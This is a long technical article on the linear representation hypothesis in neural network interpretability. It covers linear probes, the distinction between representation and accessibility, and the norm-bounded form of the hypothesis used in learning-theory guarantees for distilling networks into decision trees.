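# The linear representation hypothesis for neural network features and its role in efficient learning guarantees

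## Activations, features and the cost of learning a function

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a trained neural network stores high-level properties of its input, such as whether a text is a question, in a form that can be recovered by multiplying each of the numbers the network computes along the way by a fixed coefficient and adding the results. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what networks compute internally, use it to justify many of their tools. The hypothesis also serves as an assumption in mathematical proofs. If a network satisfies a strict enough form of it, an algorithm can provably convert the network into a short set of readable rules, and do so quickly. Those proofs draw on computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and time it takes to learn a function.

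### Activations as a vector

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a total z, and applies a fixed non-linear function to z. The output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which sets negative totals to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

*Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2020) reproduces an example from the textbook *Deep Learning*, a network with two neurons that computes XOR, the function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The first neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the second computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). On the input (1, 1), their activations are 2 and 1, which form the vector φ(x) = (2, 1). The function φ, which maps every input x to its vector of m activations (here m = 2), is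 the network's representation map. In *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024), φ usually includes the activations of every internal neuron, so m can be very large, though φ can also represent a single layer.

The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, so (1, −2)·(2, 1) = 2 − 2 = 0. The norm of a vector is its length by Pythagoras' theorem: the norm of (2, 1) is √(4 + 1), about 2.24. No input gives this network a longer activation vector, so B = 2.24 (rounded) serves as an upper bound on the length of φ(x). A linear function of the activations is an inner product w·φ(x) with some fixed coefficient vector w, and three choices of w give three familiar functions:

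| Input (x₁, x₂) | φ(x) | w = (1, −2): XOR | w = (0, 1): AND | w = (1, −1): OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

XOR is not a linear function of its inputs. A linear function that equals 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must equal 2 at (1, 1), where XOR is 0. The two neurons compute non-linear functions of the inputs, and XOR is a weighted sum of their outputs.

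The example also shows two ways to fail. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations, so nobody can recover x₁ from φ(x) by any method. The function "both inputs are 0" fails differently. The activations do determine it, since only (0, 0) gives the zero vector, but w·(0, 0) is 0 for every w, and the function should equal 1 there. The information is present, and a purely linear readout still misses it. (A third neuron that always outputs 1 would repair this.)

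### Where the hypothesis came from

The best-known early evidence comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as if a single direction in the space represented gender. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this kind but below 30% on a larger and more varied benchmark.

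*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced a more systematic method. A linear probe is a linear function fitted to a network's activations to predict some property of the input, while the network itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. They attached probes to successive layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each to predict the image's category. The error rate on held-out images was 99% at the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step in between. This regularity is surprising because the training objective directly encourages only the final layer to be linearly readable.

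Deeper layers put information about the category into a more usable form, but they cannot add to it, because each layer computes its output from the previous one. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a dump of the photograph's raw file data. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph helps someone in danger from the lion. A successful probe does not prove that training produced the feature, however, because in their experiments on handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

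Lee and colleagues review later work on the limits of probes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang argued that a powerful enough probe may learn the task by itself and so reveal little about the network, which is one reason to keep probes simple. But in 2021, Jennifer White and colleagues recovered grammatical structure more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones. Information may therefore be present even when a linear probe fails to find it.

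Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its current name in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They proposed that a network's activations can be broken down into separately understandable features, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. Part of their argument is that a neuron first takes an inner product with the previous layer's activations, so the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature has its own direction. They call such features "linearly accessible". A non-linear encoding would require extra layers.

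They were less sure what a feature is. The broadest definition they considered counts any function of the input as a feature, which troubled them because an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" then qualifies as much as "cat" does. They preferred, loosely, to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The broad definition, under which "the text is a question" and "x₁ and not x₂" are both features, is adequate for learning theory. A theorem specifies in advance which functions it assumes to be readable, and the proof doesn't depend on whether those functions are natural.

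Lee and colleagues trace the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science study about whether people picture numerical samples along an imaginary line. They found five papers using the term by the end of 2022. The total reached 16 in 2023, 165 in 2024 and 612 by December 2025. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls the hypothesis a pillar of interpretability work but says there is no consensus on its correct formulation.

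### What it costs to learn a function

The difference between having information and being able to use it is also central to computational learning theory. Suppose a function has d binary inputs. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of d, such as d² or d³, and in exponential time if it grows more like 2^d. When d = 100, d² is 10,000 steps, while 2^d is about 10³⁰, more than any computer could finish. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) counts a function as learnable only if a machine can learn it in a "feasible (i.e., polynomial) number of steps".

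Valiant's framework is now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". An unknown function f belongs to a known class, and an unknown probability distribution produces inputs. The learner sees random inputs x with their labels f(x) and must output a hypothesis h. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) sets out a version in which the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output an h that differs from f on a fresh input with probability at most ε. This must hold for every distribution. The learner needs the allowance ε because it may never see some rare input, and δ because it may draw a very unrepresentative sample.

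Clauses are the simplest example. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a set of literals whose AND equals 1 when all of them are true. (Logicians often use "clause" for an OR of literals, but this section follows Boix-Adserà.) An algorithm can learn an unknown clause by starting with all 2d literals of the d variables and removing every literal that is false in some example with label 1. This never removes a literal in the true clause, and with enough examples, few of the other literals that matter remain.

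A learner that picks a function fitting all its data from a finite set H of candidates needs at most (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) examples. Here H contains 3^d clauses, because each variable can appear plain, negated or not at all. For d = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is roughly 2,260 examples, and a computer does the crossing-out in an instant.

A k-junta is a function of d binary variables that depends on only k of them. In Servedio's example, d = 1,000, k = 3, and the function equals 1 if x₁ is true and x₃₇₅ is false, or if x₁ is false and x₈₈₈ is true. The obvious way to learn a junta is to go through every set of k variables and check whether some function of those variables fits the labels. For k = 3 there are about 166 million sets, which is manageable. For k = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10²³, which makes the search impractical, even though the bound above requires only about 15,000 examples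 with the same ε and δ, few enough to fit on a laptop.

Servedio knows of no algorithm for arbitrary distributions that is faster than brute force, which takes about d^k steps. Under a common assumption from cryptography, Vardi (2026) shows in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* that no algorithm for arbitrary distributions runs in polynomial time, even when k is somewhat below log d.

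Juntas are easier to learn with query access. Valiant already distinguished a routine that supplies random examples from an "oracle" that answers questions about inputs the learner chooses. With an oracle, a learner can find the relevant variables of a junta by binary search. It starts with two inputs on which the function gives different values, and builds a third that agrees with the first on half of the variables where the two differ and with the second on the other half. The function's value on the third input must differ from its value on one of the original two, so the learner keeps that pair, which differs on only half as many variables. With 1,000 variables, about ten queries isolate one relevant variable. Repeating the search gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d and 2^k, so k is no longer in the exponent of d. Anyone who has a trained network can query it in this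 way by running it on chosen inputs.

Decision trees are a richer class. A decision tree asks yes/no questions about single variables, each answer determining the next question, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. Servedio's junta makes a small one. The root tests x₁. If x₁ is true, the tree tests x₃₇₅ and outputs 1 when that variable is false and 0 when it is true. If x₁ is false, the tree tests x₈₈₈ and outputs its value. Three tests and four leaves make a tree of size s = 7, counting all nodes, and its depth r is 2, because no path contains more than two tests. (Servedio and Vardi count only the leaves, which changes the size by at most a factor of two.)

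The best known algorithm for learning trees from random examples under any distribution, published by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler in 1989, takes d^O(log s) steps. This is far below exponential but still impractical at moderate sizes. For d = s = 1,000, it is about 10³⁰ steps, ignoring constants. Queries help less than they did with juntas. Servedio lists query algorithms that learn to predict a tree's output in polynomial time, but the hypotheses they produce are not small trees. Boix-Adserà notes that recovering a small tree from evaluations alone is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known.

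But someone who has the network itself can also inspect its activations. Each node of a tree corresponds to a clause, the set of literals that must be true for an input to reach that node. The small tree above has seven clauses: the empty clause at the root, {x₁} and {¬x₁} one level down, and four two-literal clauses at the leaves, such as {¬x₁, x₈₈₈}. Boix-Adserà treats the AND functions of these clauses as the tree's intermediate computations. If a network that has learned the tree also computes these functions internally, in a form that a weighted sum can read, then a linear probe can check for {¬x₁, x₈₈₈} directly, while a learner with only inputs and outputs would have to infer it. Boix-Adserà calls learning with access to the source model PAC-distillation. His main question about neural networks is whether a network's knowledge can be extracted efficiently if the network linearly encodes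 the steps of its own computation.

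## What it means for a feature to be represented linearly

Answering Boix-Adserà's question requires a definition of "linearly encodes", and researchers have defined it in several ways. Some definitions concern vectors that a network adds to its activations, others concern numbers that an observer can read from those activations, and a few also require the network to use the feature. The same feature in a network can satisfy the first kind of definition but not the second.

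### Features as directions

Elhage and colleagues' claim that features are directions in activation space does not specify how many features it covers or what a direction is used for. The direction might be a vector that the network adds to its activations whenever the text is a question, or a vector whose inner product with the activations lets a researcher detect questions. Elhage and colleagues treated being able to detect a feature this way as a consequence of the network having added its vector.

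*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis by how many features they cover. The weak version holds that "some or many features used by neural networks are represented as atoms", where an atom is a direction with a specific function in the network. The strong version holds that "all (or the vast majority of)" features are represented this way. Smith considers the weak version well supported but the strong one much more speculative, because finding many linear features is poor evidence that a network has no other kind.

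Smith distinguished both versions from the further assumption that a person can understand each atom in isolation. For example, a network might have a direction for something like a loop counter in a program, which has a clear role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", and thought that one objection had always been enough to refute versions that include this assumption. Learning theory does not need the assumption, since its proofs do not require the features to be natural.

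Lee and colleagues restate the strong version as a claim about all features, omitting Smith's parenthesis. A single counterexample would refute this claim, and they list several, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version is much harder to refute because it covers only some features, so a defender can say that any feature found to be nonlinear was never one of them. Two studies of what seems to be the same feature may also be about different features. For example, the gender difference between "king" and "queen" is not the same as the gender bias in a sentence about a nurse. A result about one language model also may not hold for its successor.

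The weak version, that some features are linear, is literally true if even one linear feature exists. It therefore does not imply that a probe will find a particular feature, such as the clause {¬x₁, x₈₈₈}.

### Adding a vector and reading a value

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, split the hypothesis into two mathematical claims. Let z₁, z₂ and so on be features, each a function that assigns a number to every input. Linear representation means that there are fixed vectors a₁, a₂, … such that

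φ(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + …

for every input x. The whole activation vector is then a sum with one vector per feature, multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·φ(x) differs from zᵢ(x) by less than some tolerance ε, for every x in a chosen set of inputs. Representation is a condition on how the network builds φ(x), and accessibility is a condition on how an observer may recover the feature.

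Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy", in a layer of two neurons. Suppose that a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). These directions are about 53 degrees apart, well short of a right angle. The probes b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25) nevertheless read both features exactly:

| Text is about | φ(x) | b_cat·φ(x) | b_happy·φ(x) | a_cat·φ(x) |
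|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| happiness | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| a happy cat | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The last column shows the scores when the cat feature's representation vector is also used as its probe. A happy text without a cat scores 0.6, an error that Garg and colleagues call interference. The proper cat probe avoids this error because b_cat·a_happy = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. So a feature's probe has to be orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors don't have to be orthogonal to one another.

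The corrected probes are longer than the feature vectors. Both probes have length 1.25, although a_cat and a_happy have length 1. For two unit vectors at an angle θ, the exact probes have length 1/sin θ, which is about 9.6 when the directions are only 6 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues start from a large set of nearly orthogonal vectors, add a multiple of one extra vector to every representation vector, and add the same multiple of a different extra vector to every probe. The two extra vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to everything else, so they barely affect the readings. With a large enough multiple, however, all the features can have almost the same direction, and each feature's direction can be almost at right angles to its own probe. Linearity alone therefore doesn't guarantee that each probe nearly coincides with its feature's direction or that different features are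 nearly orthogonal, but both hold if every vector has length close to 1 and the readings are close to exact.

Suppose a third feature, "question", has the vector (0, 1) in the same layer. The network still represents all three features linearly, since φ(x) is the sum of their vectors weighted by the feature values, but linear probes can no longer read all three exactly. An exact probe for "question" must give 0 on both a_cat and a_happy. Those two vectors span the plane, so the only such probe is (0, 0), which also gives 0 on questions. More generally, if the probes and representation vectors have two entries each, the 3 × 3 matrix of inner products bᵢ·aⱼ has rank at most 2. Exact readout of every combination of feature values would require that matrix to be the identity, which has rank 3.

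The information survives all the same. If every feature is either 0 or 1, the eight combinations give eight different activation vectors, so a lookup table would recover all three features. Nor does it always take a lookup table. The second activation is at least 1 for every question and at most 0.8 for everything else, so comparing it with 0.9 detects questions perfectly. A similar test on the first activation detects cats. No such test works for "happy", because (0.6, 0.8) lies inside the square whose corners are the four unhappy combinations, and a straight line cannot separate a point from a square around it. Hence "linearly readable" can mean that a linear function equals the feature, approximates it, or falls on the correct side of a threshold, and these are different requirements. (If at most one feature is active at a time, a threshold works for "happy" as well. How many features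 a layer can make readable when few are active is a question about capacity, which comes later.)

XOR shows that a probe can also read features that do not appear in the sum. No linear function of x₁ and x₂ equals XOR, but suppose that a layer has three activations, φ(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). On binary inputs, XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so the coefficient vector (1, 1, −2) reads it exactly. Most obviously, φ(x) is a sum over the features x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, which omits XOR. It is also a sum over x₁, x₂ and XOR, with the vectors (1, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, −0.5). Both sums give identical activations on every input, so neither list is the network's true set of features without some further criterion, such as a preference for few active features. Accessibility avoids this problem, because one can check whether XOR is accessible without first settling what the other features are.

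The choice of the list of concepts matters in longer examples too. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, formalise the hypothesis as a sum of one vector per concept, and consider a network that has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7. If the concepts are the numbers 2, 1 and 7, the sum is the same for 2, 7, 1, and the order is lost. Concepts such as "7 in third place" would preserve the order, but their experiments with 20 symbols in 6 positions would need 120 of them, and natural language would need far more. They instead use one vector for each symbol and one for each position, and build the vector for a pair by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. The activations are a fixed linear transformation of the sum of these products. In small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences, activations constructed this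 way led to the correct output in 99.97% of cases. A linear operation can still recover the symbol in a given position if the position vectors are linearly independent, even though a simple list of independent concepts describes the network badly.

### Contrasts between words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to connect adding vectors with reading values in language models. They found three notions of linear representation in earlier work. The subspace notion requires that the vector differences between "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and other such pairs all lie along one line. The measurement notion requires that a linear probe predict the concept's value. The intervention notion requires that adding a fixed vector, often called a steering vector, change the concept without changing other concepts.

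Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that can vary in isolation, such as the gender of a noun or the language of a text. They define each concept by word pairs, such as ("king", "queen") for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, since one word cannot undergo both.

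Their proofs start from the last step of a language model. The model has turned the text x into a vector λ(x), and it stores a vector γ(y) for each word y. It gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the constant of proportionality, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Suppose the subspace notion holds for gender, so that every such difference between word vectors is a positive multiple of one vector γ̄. Then the log-odds of the feminine word are a positive multiple of λ(x)·γ̄, which is a linear measurement of the text's vector. The multiple may differ between "king"/"queen" and "roi"/"reine".

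Intervening on a concept uses a second vector. Two contexts can differ only in what they imply about gender, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Suppose that all such differences between text vectors are positive multiples of a vector λ̄. Park and colleagues prove that λ̄·γ̄ is positive for gender itself, while the inner product of gender's λ̄ with the γ̄ of any separable concept is zero. Adding λ̄ to a text's vector therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". As in the cat example, the vector added to change one concept must be orthogonal to the vector that reads the other.

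Each concept has two vectors, one for reading the concept and one for adding it, and they live in different spaces. The ordinary inner product doesn't give a reliable way to convert one into the other, because training does not determine the geometry. If we apply any invertible matrix A to all the word vectors and the inverse transpose of A to all the text vectors, every probability stays the same. But the angles between concepts can change, so two models that make identical predictions may have different angles between the same concepts.

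Park and colleagues remove this freedom by choosing an inner product, which they call a causal inner product, that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. A general inner product of u and v has the form u·(Mv) for a suitable matrix M. In the cat example, let M have the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Then M converts each concept's vector for adding into its vector for reading, since M a_cat = (1, −0.75) = b_cat and M a_happy = (0, 1.25) = b_happy. The two vectors for adding are orthogonal under the new inner product, since a_cat·(M a_happy) = (1, 0)·(0, 1.25) = 0. Park and colleagues' theorem goes in the opposite direction, from γ̄ to λ̄. It requires that the vectors for each concept and for other concepts separable from it form a basis of the space, with one concept per dimension.

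Park and colleagues estimate M indirectly because nobody has a list of thousands of separable concepts. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is independent of the value of any concept separable from it. Under this assumption, knowing that the word is French doesn't help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption narrows M to a family of matrices with one free parameter per dimension. They have no principle for choosing among these matrices, so they use the simplest one, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

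In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts lined up much better than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Adding enough of the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. Most separable concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, but this is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can make them more so. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same orthogonality practically everywhere, even where it should not appear. The "queen" result is better support for the theory because it does not depend on orthogonality.

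The unification applies only to the last layer. Every step above uses the formula that turns λ(x) into word probabilities, and this formula does not apply to intermediate layers because more non-linear layers lie between them and the output. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate activations. Their follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), covers features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", but Lee and colleagues point out that it also concerns only the last layer.

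Lee and colleagues also offer a link that holds at any layer. Adding αv to the activations changes the reading of a probe with coefficient vector v by α times the squared length of v. This result is correct but describes only the probe, and does not show that later layers respond to the addition. Park and colleagues could prove such a response for the output probabilities, but their theorem does not cover the middle layers, where experiments tend to find the clearest linear features.

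### Which representations count as the same

Some transformations of a model's vectors leave its behaviour unchanged, and this affects every definition so far. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which changes to the activations count as mere changes of description.

Doubling the second activation in the cat example is such a change. The vectors for adding become (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.6), and the probes must become (1, −0.375) and (0, 0.625) to give the same readings as before. The probes' second coordinates halve because those of the vectors for adding double. The cosine of the angle between a_happy and b_happy rises from 0.8 to about 0.94, although no feature becomes easier or harder to read.

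If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, A also transforms the vectors added to them, and the inverse transpose of A transforms the probes. Added vectors and probes are easy to confuse because computers store both as lists of numbers of the same length. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only conversion from probes to added vectors consistent with all these transformations sends every probe to zero. Any other conversion requires choosing an inner product, and Park and colleagues made that choice explicit.

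Yao and colleagues compare three groups of transformations. The larger the group, the fewer properties it preserves, and so the fewer one can attribute to the representation itself. Affine transformations, the largest group, apply any invertible matrix and add a constant shift. They do not change whether a linear function with a constant term can read a feature, so this question does not depend on a choice of geometry. Only similarity transformations, which combine rotations, reflections, uniform rescalings and shifts, preserve angles and cosines. Only isometries, which are similarity transformations without rescaling, also preserve norms and distances.

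Their examples suggest that researchers often switch between these standards without noticing. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues estimated a vector for a language model's tendency to refuse requests. In one experiment they added the vector at its full length. In another they removed the activations' component along the vector's direction, an operation that doesn't depend on its length. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues accept both results but object to the combined conclusion that a single "direction" was responsible, because the first experiment used a vector with a length and the second used only a line.

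A transformer, the usual design for language models, compares positions in a text through the inner products of "query" and "key" vectors. In the basic design, one can transform all the queries by any invertible matrix and adjust the keys to compensate, without changing any output. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can therefore give different cosines between the same two keys.

### A claim that an experiment can refute

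Lee and colleagues conclude that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-posed question. Their definition specifies a model, a location in the model, a feature, a distribution of inputs, a way to measure error and a tolerance. The feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the activations at that location, plus a constant, predicts it with an average error within the tolerance. Because the definition specifies each of these, an experiment can refute the claim for the case at hand.

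XOR shows why each item is needed. The location matters because XOR is not linear at the input but is linear at the layer that contains x₁x₂. The distribution matters too, since XOR equals x₁ + x₂ on data in which x₁ and x₂ are never both 1, which makes it linear already at the input. The exact choice of feature had a large effect in a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, where linear probes were far better at telling "my" stones from "your" stones than black from white. The constant is also needed, because without it "both inputs are 0" cannot be read linearly from the two-neuron XOR network.

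Lee and colleagues use the word "represented" in their definition, but they are describing what Garg and colleagues call accessibility. Lee and colleagues do not require the activations to be a sum with one vector per feature. They also allow errors on rare inputs, because they average the error over the distribution, whereas Garg and colleagues bound it on every input in their set.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. Probes can test formation, the step from the input to readable activations. Use is the step from those activations to the output. Establishing it requires changing the activations to alter the feature's value and checking that the output changes as it would if the feature had really been different. A probe alone cannot show this, however accurate it is.

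A probe can read a feature that the network does not use. For example, we could add to the XOR network a third input x₃ and a third neuron that copies x₃, and have the output ignore that neuron. A probe would read x₃ with no error, but changing the third neuron's activation would have no effect on the output. Trained networks are seldom this simple, but they can carry plenty of information about the input that plays no part in a given answer. A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a successful probe that the network uses a feature, provided that the intervention changes that feature and little else.

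### The version in learning theory

Boix-Adserà's algorithm assumes that every feature in a named set equals w·φ(x) for all inputs x, with a coefficient vector w of length at most τ. He calls this assumption the τ-LRH. In Garg and colleagues' terms, it is linear accessibility with no error on any input. The τ-LRH does not require φ(x) to be a sum of feature vectors. It also does not involve word pairs or output probabilities, so φ may come from any layer or from all of them together, without Park and colleagues' restriction to the last layer.

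Smith's distinction between "some" and "all" also no longer matters, since the theorem specifies the set of features. For a decision tree, the set contains the AND function of the clause at every node. Representing these functions linearly requires more than representing the individual variables linearly. If a layer's activations are just x₁ and x₂, for example, AND is not a linear function of them, for the same reason that XOR is not. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, describes the same gap geometrically. If each attribute has a direction and a threshold, the inputs with a given attribute lie on one side of a boundary, and the inputs with several attributes lie in the intersection of several such regions. That intersection is generally not the region on one side of a single boundary. Evidence that a network has linear directions for simple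 attributes is therefore no evidence that it has them for the combinations the algorithm has to read.

The limit on the length of w makes the assumption more sensitive to the details of a network than plain accessibility is. In the two-neuron XOR network, the only coefficient vector that gives XOR is (1, −2), whose length is about 2.24. Doubling the second neuron's incoming weights and constant, and halving its outgoing weight, leaves the network's function unchanged, but the coefficient vector for XOR becomes (1, −1), whose length is about 1.41. With τ = 2, the rescaled network satisfies the assumption for XOR and the original does not. By Yao and colleagues' standard, this makes the τ-LRH a claim about a particular set of weights. They allow such claims, but ask anyone who generalises from them to check that the result holds across training runs. Distillation starts from one particular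 network, whose weights the algorithm receives, so the restriction to particular weights does not weaken a theorem about that network. Anyone arguing that trained networks in general satisfy the assumption would need to check it across training runs.

The τ-LRH requires a network to compute certain features in a linearly readable form, whether or not it uses them. The assumption therefore holds for the AND of ¬x₁ and x₈₈₈ if the network computes it in that form and later layers ignore it, but fails if later layers depend on the clause and only a non-linear function can recover it. This is the right condition for an algorithm that needs the values of AND functions to build a tree, because a readable value is equally helpful whether or not the network uses it. But the condition also limits what the finished tree reveals about the network. A tree that tests x₁ and then x₈₈₈ can match the network's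 outputs, even though the network may have computed them differently.

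## The norm-bounded assumption and the probe that tests it

Boix-Adserà's assumption differs from plain linear accessibility because it puts a limit τ on the length of the coefficient vector. Without a limit, one can write down a representation in which every function of the input is linear, so the assumption would not distinguish the functions a network has made easy to read from any others. The limit also determines how many examples a linear probe needs for its result to be trustworthy.

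### The definition, part by part

A network satisfies the τ-LRH with respect to a set G of functions if every g in G has a coefficient vector w, with norm ‖w‖ at most τ, such that

w·φ(x) = g(x) for all inputs x.

For a decision tree, G includes the AND function of the empty clause at the root, which equals 1 on every input. The two-neuron XOR network's activations are all zero on the input (0, 0), and the definition has no constant term, so the network fails the assumption for every decision tree, however large τ is.

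Each feature has its own coefficient vector, and the definition requires only that the vector exist. The same τ applies to all of them, so the hardest feature to read determines how large τ must be.

Boix-Adserà allows φ to be the activations from all layers, the activations from one layer, or the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one weight changes. So if a feature is linear in the gradient, a small adjustment of the weights would, to a first approximation, add that feature to the output.

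Adding activations to φ never increases the τ that a feature needs, since w can be zero on the new entries. But it can increase the norm of φ(x), which raises B, and it makes every probe slower to compute. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, recommend the smallest representation that still satisfies the assumption, because the running-time bounds depend on m.

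A single wrong value among the 2^d inputs violates the condition "for all inputs x". Boix-Adserà considers an approximate form more natural. The (τ, ε)-LRH under a distribution D requires only that the average of (w·φ(x) − g(x))² over inputs from D be at most ε, again with ‖w‖ ≤ τ. For simplicity, he proves his theorem for trees under the exact form, but he says the guarantees could be extended to the approximate one.

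With τ = 2, the XOR network fails the exact assumption for XOR, but it satisfies the approximate form with ε = 0.005 if the four inputs are equally likely. The vector (0.92, −1.77) has length just under 2, and its readings on (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.07, so the average squared error is about 0.004.

But the tolerance ε must be small relative to the feature's average squared value. On uniformly random inputs, the AND of k literals equals 1 with probability 2^−k, so the zero vector, which always predicts 0, has an average squared error of 2^−k. If ε is 2^−k or larger, every network passes. For a clause with k literals, Boix-Adserà's algorithm therefore uses ε = 2^−(k+3), an eighth of the zero vector's error.

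### Why τ means little without B

Suppose we double every activation of a network and halve the weights that read them, so that the outputs stay the same. Every coefficient vector can then be half as long, so τ halves while B doubles. A value such as τ = 2 is therefore uninformative by itself. The bounds below use the product τB, which does not change when we rescale φ as a whole. This product is at least 1 for any feature that reaches the value 1, because |w·φ(x)| ≤ ‖w‖‖φ(x)‖.

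The product still depends on how large the neurons' activations are relative to one another. In the XOR network, both B and the length of the coefficient vector are √5, so their product is 5. Doubling only the second activation raises B to √8 and shortens the vector to √2, which gives a product of 4.

τB has a simple geometric meaning when a feature takes only the values 0 and 1. All activation vectors with value 0 lie on one flat surface, those with value 1 lie on a parallel surface, and the distance between the surfaces is 1/‖w‖. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses the same relation to derive support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two groups by the widest possible gap. Widening the gap is equivalent to shortening w. If τB = 10, the gap is at least a tenth of B. If τB is a million, the gap may be as small as a millionth of B, and small disturbances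 to the activations could hide it.

### What the limit rules out

Suppose a representation has one coordinate for each of the 2^d possible inputs. On input x, the coordinate for x is 1 and all the others are 0, so B = 1. Every function g is linear in this representation, because the coefficient vector can be a lookup table whose entry for x is g(x).

An AND of k literals equals 1 on 2^(d−k) inputs, so the table's coefficient vector contains that many ones and has length 2^((d−k)/2). For k = 2, this is 2⁹ = 512 with 20 variables and about 6 × 10¹⁴ with 100. Tolerating some error helps only a little. The best way to shorten the vector is to shrink all its entries by the same factor. In the 20-variable case, an average squared error of 1/32 (the algorithm's tolerance for two literals) still requires a length of about 331.

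A different representation contains the constant 1, the 20 variables and the 190 products of two variables. It has 211 coordinates, so B = √211, or about 14.5. The AND of ¬x₁ and ¬x₂ equals 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂, whose coefficient vector has length 2. No other two-literal AND needs a longer vector, so τ = 2 is enough for all of them and τB is about 29, compared with 512 for the lookup table. Both representations make these functions exactly linear, but the lookup table does not group any inputs together.

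The difference also affects learning from examples. With the lookup table, each example reveals the coefficient for only one input, so 1,000 examples would leave the coefficients for more than a million of the 1,048,576 inputs undetermined.

A milder version of the problem occurs in real networks, which don't have one neuron per input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a sufficiently large set of random non-linear features almost always allows a linear readout of any target in a broad class of functions. In the paper's simulation, a network with random weights received 256 fixed non-linear functions of two hidden variables. Once the network had about 100 neurons, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly, matching the readout from a trained network.

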